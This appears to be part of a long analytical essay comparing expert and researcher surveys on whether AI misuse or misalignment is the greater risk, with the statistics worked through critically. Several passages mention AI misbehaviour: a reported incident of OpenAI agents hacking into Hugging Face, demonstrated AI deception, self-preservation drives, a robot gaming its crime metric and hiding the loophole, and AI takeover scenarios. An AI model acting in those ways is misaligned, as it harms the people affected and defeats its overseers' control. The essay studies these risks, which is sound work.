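The panel's category for misalignment covers AI systems that act against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users. The category closest to large-scale misuse, weapons and cyberattacks, covers people using AI to write malware, build weapons or cause mass harm. The table compares these two categories with three other risks that the panel considered severe. Its last column comes from a separate question, in which the whole panel saw all 24 risks and picked the three that concerned them most.

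| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Experts placing it in their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | at most 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | at most 21.6% |

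The 17 per cent for misalignment is the sum of the remaining 9 per cent and the reported 8-point fall. The figure for its share of top concerns is an upper limit because misalignment was not among the five risks experts picked most often.

The experts' estimates for the two risks are close. Under business as usual, they put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks about four percentage points higher than from misalignment, and with mitigations three points higher. The 95 per cent interval around the 21 per cent estimate for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5, which includes the 17 per cent estimate for misalignment. The experts also thought ordinary precautions would help about equally with both, cutting the chance of catastrophe by just over two-fifths for weapons and cyberattacks and by almost half for misalignment.

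The closeness depends partly on where the severity scale stops. A loss of $100 billion, a worldwide dictatorship and human extinction all count as catastrophic, which is the top score of 5. Both of the disasters in Maria's estimates would score 5, although she expected one to kill 800 times as many people as the other. An expert who worries about misalignment because it could kill everyone cannot rate it any higher. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels are not equivalent across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

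Cyberattacks may also meet the financial threshold more easily than other risks. The threshold was 10 billion dollars in a pilot test, but the team raised it to 100 billion because some existing harms, including cybercrime, already cost more than 10 billion a year. If an expert added up losses over the whole period, AI-assisted cybercrime costing 20 billion a year for five years would reach the new threshold. That would be serious, but very different from an engineered pandemic, and misalignment has no comparable record of annual losses. Some of the 21 per cent may therefore reflect expensive crime rather than mass death.

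Different people also produced the two estimates. On the panel, 84 experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 of misalignment. Specialists may overrate the danger in their own field, and there is no reason to expect both groups to do so equally. The absolute numbers are probably too high as well. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with mitigations, it put environmental harm at 12 per cent, the same as weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do.

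The average for misalignment also hides a disagreement. In comments circulated during the last round, some experts pointed out that researchers had already demonstrated deception by AI systems, while few organisations had adopted suitable controls. Others thought that AI had no real goals, and one doubted that any existing tool was advanced enough to form its own. If, for example, a quarter of the raters gave misalignment a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 6 per cent, the average would be 17 per cent, an estimate none of them held. The panel finished in November 2025, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems, so the doubters had not seen those cases.

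### Is the gap wider in concern than in estimated harm?

When experts picked three risks from 24, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, at least five points ahead of misalignment. Picking risks this way is closer to naming a main worry, which a University College London survey of about four thousand AI researchers measured, than to estimating harm. The gap in the estimated chance of catastrophe was about four points, so experts might worry more about misuse than their own estimates justify.

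The figures are consistent with this conclusion but do not establish it. The five-point gap is in the share of experts and the four-point gap is in estimated probability, so the first is not meaningfully larger than the second. Ratios are a fairer comparison, and the estimated chance of catastrophe is about 1.24 times as high for weapons and cyberattacks as for misalignment. If misalignment's share of top concerns was at its upper limit, the ratio for concern is also 1.24. The gap in concern is clearly wider only if misalignment's share was well below that limit. At 13 per cent, for instance, experts would have picked weapons and cyberattacks twice as often as misalignment.

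There is good reason to expect a wider gap, however. When experts can pick only a limited number of risks, a small difference in estimates can decide whether a risk is picked at all. If all 272 experts agreed exactly with the panel's average estimates and picked the risks most likely to cause a catastrophe, nobody would pick misalignment, because at least three risks have higher estimates. Misalignment would get 0 per cent and weapons and cyberattacks 100 per cent, although everyone's estimates for the two were only four points apart.

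The picks also came from the whole panel, including people who did not consider themselves knowledgeable about misalignment. Saeri and colleagues suggest that familiar or vivid risks may come to mind more easily when experts judge areas outside their own, and that some experts may care about harms the severity scale does not capture well. The two measures can produce different rankings, as with overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth in severity. Most experts left even the most popular pick, weapons and cyberattacks, out of their top three.

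### Where "dangerous capabilities" belongs

"Dangerous capabilities", the risk with the highest estimated chance of catastrophe in the table, does not fit clearly under either misuse or misalignment. It covers AI systems that become able to cause mass harm through, for example, deception, hacking, designing weapons or copying themselves. By definition, the harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or system failures. Saeri and colleagues place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could also come about through misalignment or accident. They concede that the two categories overlap, and that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly fits both.

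It also overlaps with misalignment, whose definition mentions systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to separate these categories. OpenAI's agents behaved in a way their developer did not intend, which is misalignment, and they could do it only because they were good at hacking, which is a dangerous capability. It was also a cyberattack, though not one that a person carried out with AI.

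At least one expert seems to have had misuse in mind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's project page, quotes a comment that first describes dangerous capabilities as difficult to predict and control, then warns that "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains". Another expert could have given the same rating while thinking of a system that escapes its developers, and we can't tell from the ratings how many experts had each risk in mind.

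The result of grouping the 24 risks into misalignment and misuse depends on where dangerous capabilities are placed. They were among the top three concerns of 21.6 per cent of the panel. Counting them with misalignment gives a combined share of between 21.6 and 43.2 per cent, depending on misalignment's own share and on how many experts picked both. The study also classes disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale as misuse, and 22.1 per cent chose that risk. Together with weapons and cyberattacks, it gives misuse a share of between 26.8 and 48.9 per cent. These ranges overlap, so either group could be ahead. Counting dangerous capabilities as misuse instead would put misuse ahead again.

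False information is hard to compare across the two surveys for the same reason. AI Impacts used deepfakes as its example, which suggests deliberate deception. The Delphi study separates deliberate disinformation from "false information", which AI systems spread inadvertently. This second category counts as an accident under the definitions used for the concern gap, and the panel rated it the fifth most severe of the 24 risks.

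## What four thousand AI researchers named as their main worry

AI Impacts and the MIT and Queensland team each gave respondents a list of risks, but a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers afterwards. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent of answers, compared with 4.0 per cent for alignment and control and 3.4 per cent for existential risk. An open question avoids the bias that can come from listing four kinds of misuse beside one kind of misalignment, but the result still depends on how the answers are grouped.

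### Who answered, and how the team sorted the answers

No register of AI researchers exists, so for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found researchers through arXiv, an online archive where papers are posted, often before peer review. They collected 43,325 articles on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from January 2020 to February 2024, and invited 99,516 randomly chosen authors, out of 165,226, to take a survey. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, with two reminders and no payment.

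The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, of whom only 5,318 finished. The team analysed 4,260 responses, and 3,718 of those included an answer to the open question, which is just under 4 per cent of the people invited. AI Impacts, which paid its respondents, had a response rate of 15 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, but how it biased the results is hard to guess, since people who fear extinction and people tired of hearing about it both had a reason to reply.

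About 77 per cent of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, 71 per cent had doctorates and 81 per cent were men. They came from 92 countries, although the survey was available only in English. The survey also reached social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who apply it. A biologist who uses an image classifier to count cells probably thinks of AI as a tool that people use well or badly, and so may think of misuse before misalignment. Respondents like this were probably a minority, as three-quarters of the sample said their job mostly involved AI.

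The team first tried to sort the answers with topic-modelling software, which didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of them by hand into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 codes, with up to three for each answer. If Maria, the invented respondent from earlier, had written "criminals cloning voices to steal money", her answer could have counted under both fraud and malicious use. The published shares add up to about 137 per cent, so the average answer had nearly 1.4 codes, even though respondents were asked for one thing. Karanam, the study's primary coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

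### Two codes for misuse

The second most common code, at 9.9 per cent, is "misuse", which the team defined as incorrect or inappropriate use of AI. Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals has a separate code, "malicious use". If a nurse relied on a chatbot to calculate a dose, which it was never designed to do, that would be misuse in UCL's sense, but any resulting harm would be an accident under the definitions used for the concern gap.

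The team's own examples don't consistently follow this distinction. The sample answer for misuse describes a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. The sample for malicious use names armed forces and profit-hungry corporations, neither of which appears in the code's definition. Karanam explains that few respondents gave specific cases, so they often didn't say who would do what or whether it would be deliberate. The 9.9 per cent therefore mixes deliberate and careless use in unknown proportions.

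### How regrouping reverses the gap

The table compares deliberate with unintended harm in three ways, using the same published shares each time.

| Grouping | Deliberate harm | Unintended harm | Which leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | Malicious use 10.6, manipulation 1.9, fraud 0.9; total 13.4% | Alignment and control 4.0, existential risk 3.4; total 7.4% | Deliberate, by 6.0 points |
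| Ordinary faults added | 13.4%, as above | 7.4% plus bias 4.5, performance 4.0, black box 3.8; total 19.7% | Unintended, by 6.3 points |
| "Misuse" and misinformation also added | 13.4% plus misuse 9.9, misinformation 8.8; total 32.1% | 19.7%, as above | Deliberate, by 12.4 points |

The first row compares misuse with misalignment. The second adds worries that AI systems are inaccurate, biased or impossible to understand, so it is closer to comparing misuse with accidents. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they give opposite impressions of what researchers fear, and an advocate could accurately quote either one.

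The third row overstates concern about deliberate harm because it counts every answer about misuse or misinformation as a worry about someone's intentions. Some of those respondents presumably meant careless users, or models that make things up. If the answers under these two codes were sorted by what respondents meant, deliberate harm would lead only with at least about two-thirds of them. With an even split, each side would gain 9.35 points and unintended harm would still lead by 6.3 points.

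All these totals are upper bounds, because adding the codes counts an answer twice if it has two of them. The first row still holds, because the malicious-use code alone shows that at least 10.6 per cent of respondents named deliberate harm, while at most 7.4 per cent named alignment or existential risk. The second row is less certain, because each answer could have up to three codes, so the five codes for unintended harm could come from as few as 6.6 per cent of respondents (19.7 ÷ 3).

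The total for unintended harm would have to shrink by almost a third to equal the total for deliberate harm, and the real overlap is probably much smaller than that. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use. The separate shares for those four codes add up to 26.8 per cent, so double counting inflated the total by only about two points. The overlap could be larger for unintended harm, because people who worry about black boxes may often mention errors too, but unintended harm probably still has the larger total.

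Unintended harm would still lead by 15.9 to 13.4 if one left out the black-box answers on the grounds that opacity is a cause of harm and not itself a harm. If anything, the sample understates unintended harm, because it has fewer women than men and women were twice as likely to name bias (8 against 4 per cent). With equal numbers of women and men, about 6 per cent would have named bias.

Many of the remaining answers fit neither side of the table. Jobs, concentrated power, inequality, the profit motive and the behaviour of technology companies add up to at most 20.1 per cent. Most of these are structural risks, so Krueger's complaint that accident and misuse don't cover everything applies to up to a fifth of the answers.

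### The same researchers with a list in front of them

The survey also asked researchers to tick all the ways in which AI could harm people's lives. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77 per cent chose misinformation and fake news, 65 per cent the use of personal data without consent, and 59 per cent more cybercrime. In the open question, 8.8 per cent named misinformation, 4.0 per cent privacy, 1.2 per cent security and 0.9 per cent fraud. These figures are lower because researchers could give only one answer to the open question, and most named something else.

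The figure for existential risk needs the same caution. It shows that very few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't show that the other 97 per cent dismiss it, just as the 0.9 per cent for fraud doesn't show that researchers think fraud is rare. O'Donovan and colleagues present the figure as a corrective to the attention that AI safety pays to long-term, speculative risks. But in the AI Impacts survey, between 41 and 51 per cent gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance, and someone with that view could still answer "deepfakes" when asked for one worry. O'Donovan's team criticises that survey for asking for probabilities, which they say hides researchers' uncertainty.

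UCL took its list from a survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2023). In that survey, 72 per cent of adults expected AI to use their data without consent, 68 per cent expected it to make fake news harder to spot, and 60 per cent thought it would increase their chances of experiencing cybercrime. Researchers chose the same three harms most often, in a slightly different order. Only cybercrime is plainly deliberate, so the agreement doesn't mean that the public and researchers both put misuse ahead of misalignment.

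Views of the benefits were much further apart:

| Overall view of AI | AI researchers, 2024 | British adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More benefits than risks | 54% | 14% |
| Benefits and risks equal | 33% | 43% |
| More risks than benefits | 9% | 28% |

Another 16 per cent of the public didn't know. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that 36 per cent of the public saw no way for AI to have a positive impact, compared with less than 1 per cent of researchers. That contrast is exaggerated because the public survey asked about "your life" and UCL asked about "people's lives". Some of the 36 per cent told ONS that AI was irrelevant to them, often because of their age. Among adults with degrees, 20 per cent saw no way for AI to have a positive impact. The answers in the table don't have this problem and still differ widely, so two groups can largely agree about what might go wrong while disagreeing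 about whether the technology is worth having.

### Belief in AGI

Many of Gates's researchers doubted the alignment argument because they thought AGI was far away or impossible. UCL's data allow a rough test of how much that kind of doubt contributes to the concern gap. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 10 per cent of those who disagreed and 2 per cent of those who agreed.

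The fivefold difference between believers and doubters is large, but both percentages are small. They probably cover existential risk alone, since alignment by itself had 4.0 per cent of all answers. If the doubters had been persuaded that AGI is coming, and every respondent had answered as the existing believers did, the share for existential risk would have risen only from 3.4 to about 5 per cent, which is less than half the share for malicious use.

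The question didn't define AGI or mention a date, so someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2300 could both agree. Advocates would probably need to change beliefs about timing as well, which this survey can't test. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They may have expected both more benefit and more harm from it.

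### Do researchers see AI as a "normal technology"?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI to inventions such as electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to arrive gradually, with people and organisations staying in charge and supervising AI becoming a growing part of many people's jobs. They consider this the median outcome, not a certainty, and try to make testable predictions.

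Their view would shift safety work from aligning models to making whole systems safe, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay. In the example of the wrong dose, a hospital would put less effort into building a model that never errs and more into having a pharmacist check prescriptions and using a pump that blocks dangerous quantities. AI safety would resemble cybersecurity, where people keep finding and fixing weaknesses and never expect to finish. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the search for an aligned model depends on the assumption that AI systems will act on their own where the stakes are high, which is not how people run safety-critical systems. They also liken this search to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

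The comparison with a computer works well for misuse but less well for misalignment. A laptop maker can't tell whether the owner is writing a novel or a blackmail letter, so others, such as banks and the police, have to provide the defences. But a laptop doesn't pursue goals that its owner never gave it, so for misalignment the essay has to rely on its other claim, that people will keep AI systems from acting alone where mistakes would be disastrous.

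Critics dispute that claim in two ways. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast. The project, a research group that expects very fast progress, thinks that within two to ten years AI systems will start improving themselves in a loop, until they can do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. A pharmacist's check would offer little protection against a system that can outwit pharmacists, but this objection holds only if the project's own forecast is right. *AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is the better objection because it doesn't depend on a date, although it leaves open how abnormal AI will turn out to be. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy anyway, for nearly the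 opposite reasons.

Calling AI normal also doesn't imply that it's harmless. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The reviewer also predicts that people will misread the label.

The UCL answers support part of the normal-technology reading. The respondent who named armed forces and corporations said they were worried not about a superintelligence going rogue but about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. The UCL paper also cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who hold that view can, without contradiction, call AGI inevitable and still treat today's systems as ordinary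 tools.

But people can worry about how others will use AI and still expect it to be extraordinary. Duvenaud feared governments with advanced AI because he expected it to be so powerful, and his worry would most likely have been coded as malicious use or power concentration. The codes don't show how capable people expect AI to become.

The reading also does little to explain why malicious use comes first, though it could plausibly explain the low share of existential risk. Normal technologies cause many accidents, and most people who worry about cars worry about crashes, while few worry about drivers who run others over on purpose. If researchers thought of AI the same way, one would expect ordinary faults such as inaccurate models to rank high among their worries, as they do in the second row of the regrouping table, but one would not expect them to rank below malicious use.

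The researchers also answered in mid-2024. Tech Brew notes that this was before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It was also two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety-critical systems, because nobody had put the agents in charge of such a system, like a hospital or a power grid.

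### Who researchers think is responsible

UCL's other interpretation is that researchers see a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how people use it. The main evidence is the cluster of answers about malicious, incorrect, excessive or uncritical use, which account for nearly a quarter of the total. In these answers, the technology is neutral and the harm comes from how people use it. For a researcher who thinks this way, misuse is a comfortable worry because someone else is to blame, whereas responsibility for a misaligned system falls on the people who built it. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that researchers wanted to involve the public after the technology exists, not when people are deciding what to build.

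Other answers in the survey count against this explanation. Two-thirds of respondents would hold the creators of AI systems accountable for the effects of those systems, which surprised the UCL team. Many also criticised their own field. Worries about hype, performance, concentrated power, training data, black boxes and the profit motive fall under six codes, whose shares add up to 21.1 per cent. O'Donovan and colleagues describe this group as smaller than the worries about use, but the difference is modest, since the four codes about use add up to 26.8 per cent.

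The two findings can both be true. Someone can worry most about the people who buy weapons and still hold arms dealers responsible for selling to them. The statement about creators also didn't say who the creators were. Of the sample, 77 per cent worked at universities or research organisations, and a professor could agree with the statement while thinking only of OpenAI or Google. Most respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities, which fits this interpretation. To test the division of moral labour properly, a survey would have to ask researchers about responsibility for the effects of their own work.

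*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on professional ethics, presents evidence that many AI developers feel responsible for more than their formal role. But they lack a professional community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it difficult to act on their own moral judgement. If so, a developer may talk about bad users because she can do little at work about anything else, and appealing to her conscience would achieve less than giving her some say over what her employer releases.

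## Whether knowing the safety arguments changes the priority

Researchers may rank misalignment low because they have never heard the arguments for worrying about it. Everyone is familiar with the threat from criminals, but only 41 per cent of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 had heard of AI alignment. If unfamiliarity explains the concern gap, people who know the arguments well should rank misalignment clearly ahead of misuse, and explaining the arguments to others should lead them to do the same. Safety advocates have reason to hope this is true, because informing people is easier than persuading them.

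### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how well AI experts knew the main ideas of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 answered. The sample probably included only seven or eight safety researchers, because the published shares by occupation fit a total of about 86 people, roughly the number who reached the last part of the questionnaire. Most of these safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety, where Field was also a fellow.

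Respondents rated their knowledge of four safety concepts on a five-point scale, from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Concept | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue what people want | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 23% | 58% |
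| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

Field's abstract gives the 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the experts look more ignorant than they were. The survey found that 37 per cent knew at least a little about it, so at least that many had heard of it. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Specialised terms are obscure in any field. About four in ten respondents were just as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning courses.

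The alignment problem itself was fairly well known. Only 30 per cent of the academics were unfamiliar with it, so the fellows from Cambridge don't account for the result. People who agree to answer a survey about AI safety may know more about it than their colleagues, but ignorance of the problem was probably less common than in Gates's interviews.

Field also asked participants whether they agreed with nine statements, based on objections that a language model had extracted from 42 of Gates's transcripts. The most widely accepted statement was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with 77 per cent agreeing (78 per cent in the abstract). Yet 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). These views can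 be consistent, since a researcher can think that colleagues should take a 1 per cent risk seriously and that anyone who puts it at 50 per cent is exaggerating.

Agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk is also weak evidence of concern about misalignment, because the statement doesn't specify a cause and Field never asked anyone to compare misuse with misalignment. Someone who fears engineered viruses would agree with it. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent replied that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Another thought people wrongly expected catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms.

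The answers formed two clusters, which is the finding most relevant to the concern gap. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved system. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view and contrasts it with "AI as uncontrollable agent". Someone who holds the first view has little reason to fear misalignment, since a tool has no goals that could go wrong, but has good reason to worry about who uses it.

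### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent expected AI systems to remain tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

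These percentages are based on very few people. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well enough to count as familiar, so the 15 per cent represents about four of them. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, although Field calls it strong in the conclusion. Differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (−0.23 squared is about 0.05).

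As with Gates's interviewees, the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI takeover are more likely to read about it. Safety researchers know the terms from their work, and most of them presumably chose that work because they were already concerned. If seven or eight of the roughly two dozen people who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were safety researchers, the correlation might be much weaker without them.

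Field's data show why the inference is risky. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so by the same reasoning a sceptic could conclude that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning. Field's explanation is that concerned people are more interested in future systems than in existing ones. That is plausible, but the same interest may also explain why they know the safety arguments.

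An experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field included a small one. Participants each read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell; Bill Joy's warning about other dangerous technologies; a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or, as a baseline, a WIRED article on a way to block malicious uses of AI. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and Aschenbrenner's frightening scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

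It's a pity that Field didn't ask participants whether misalignment or malicious use worried them more. Some participants in the experiment read the case for worrying about misalignment and others read about malicious use, so this extra question would have tested the hypothesis directly.

*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* gives a rival explanation of why machine-learning researchers have done so little about AGI. Its author agrees that good ideas about AGI have spread strangely slowly through the field, but thinks most researchers just assume that things go well by default and see no need to change anything until the evidence is overwhelming. In the author's view, most aren't confident that AGI is far off or will go well. On this account, a researcher could learn every term in Field's questionnaire and carry on as before.

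### A talk at Harvard in March 2026

A public lecture produced a clearer change than Field's passages did. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

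Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. The table excludes the one respondent who had heard nothing about the subject before.

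| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the effect. The audience chose from bands, so the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of another, and those two midpoints are 20 points apart.

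People who had heard little about the arguments changed their estimates most. This partly fits the hypothesis, since those who knew the arguments well had less left to learn. The experts' estimates, if they changed at all, went down. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, but only two of the ten lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

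Before the talk, however, familiarity didn't correlate significantly with people's estimates. Newcomers arrived about as worried as those who called themselves experts, whereas in Field's sample the unfamiliar were less worried. This is probably because everyone in the room had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Newcomers who thought the idea ridiculous mostly didn't attend, so the study can't show how the talk would have affected them. The audience's median estimate before the event was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave AI Impacts on a similar question in 2023, although that question didn't ask them to assume unimpeded development.

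The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People answered minutes after hearing Soares, a co-author of the study, make his case, and some of them may have wanted to be agreeable, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares disclose that he had both roles. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares did not survey the audience again months later, whereas Gates did so with the interviewees.

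As evidence about the concern gap, the study has the same weakness as Field's, which is that its question covers existential risk from AI of any kind. The talk was about AI that nobody can control, so most of the increase probably reflects fear of misalignment. But the talk might have convinced some listeners that superhuman AI is near, and they might have raised their estimates because they distrust the governments that would own it.

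Much longer exposure has had less effect on people who already held firm views. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with proven records, put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups read and discussed the arguments extensively, but their beliefs did not change dramatically. This shows that people who know the arguments can remain unconvinced, though few of the sceptics were AI researchers, so it doesn't show how AI researchers would respond.

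### Safety researchers' scenarios in 2020

People who work on AI safety and governance have had the longest exposure of all. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a questionnaire to 135 of them, at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then to estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to have been the cause:

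| Scenario | What happens | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Misalignment |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many AI systems learn in training to seek influence, and later fail catastrophically | Misalignment |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose influence | Misalignment |
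| War | People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI | Deliberate, though competition may have led to it |
| Misuse | People deliberately misuse AI, outside such a war | Deliberate |

Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* illustrates the third scenario with a robot policeman that must reduce the crime rate. The robot makes it as hard as possible to report crimes, then deceives everyone so that nobody closes the loophole.

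The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and for "other scenarios" it was 20 per cent. Even people who knew the case for misalignment well therefore rated misuse about as likely as each kind of misalignment. But they gave misalignment a higher total probability. The average for each of the five scenarios was between 15 and 18 per cent, so the three misalignment scenarios add up to between 45 and 54 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for war and misuse together.

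Misalignment's lead over deliberate harm may only reflect the questionnaire, which listed three kinds of misalignment and two kinds of deliberate harm. A group that gave each of these scenarios the same probability would also have favoured misalignment by three to two. Individual respondents did favour some scenarios over others, often strongly. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 64 per cent of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10 per cent or less. But their views differed so much that the averages came out nearly even. Respondents also reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

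Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, the best-known misalignment story, since their first year of working on AI safety or governance. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may only have come to think that other scenarios were likelier to happen first. Some of those scenarios are also forms of misalignment, so the shift wasn't necessarily towards misuse.

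The ranking also seems to have depended on occupation. According to Astral Codex Ten, which had seen the unpublished full results, people in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while technical people were more concerned about AI systems that optimise the wrong thing. The difference was roughly 10 versus 15 per cent, read off graphs that were hard to interpret. Both groups knew the arguments, so familiarity with them can't explain the difference. People may worry most about the problems they see at work, or they may choose to work on problems that already worry them.

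The survey predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and its scenarios overlap. It also defined an AI catastrophe so broadly that a nuclear war would count if a well-aligned AGI would have prevented it. The paper advises treating the results with caution.

### Safety leaders' priorities in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees and published the answers of the 59 who consented. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. They also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

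AI-enabled human takeover scored well above takeover by misaligned AI, with a mean of +0.78 compared with −0.14. Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73 per cent) wanted more or much more effort on AI-enabled human takeover. At first sight, the people who know the safety arguments best seem to prioritise misuse over misalignment.

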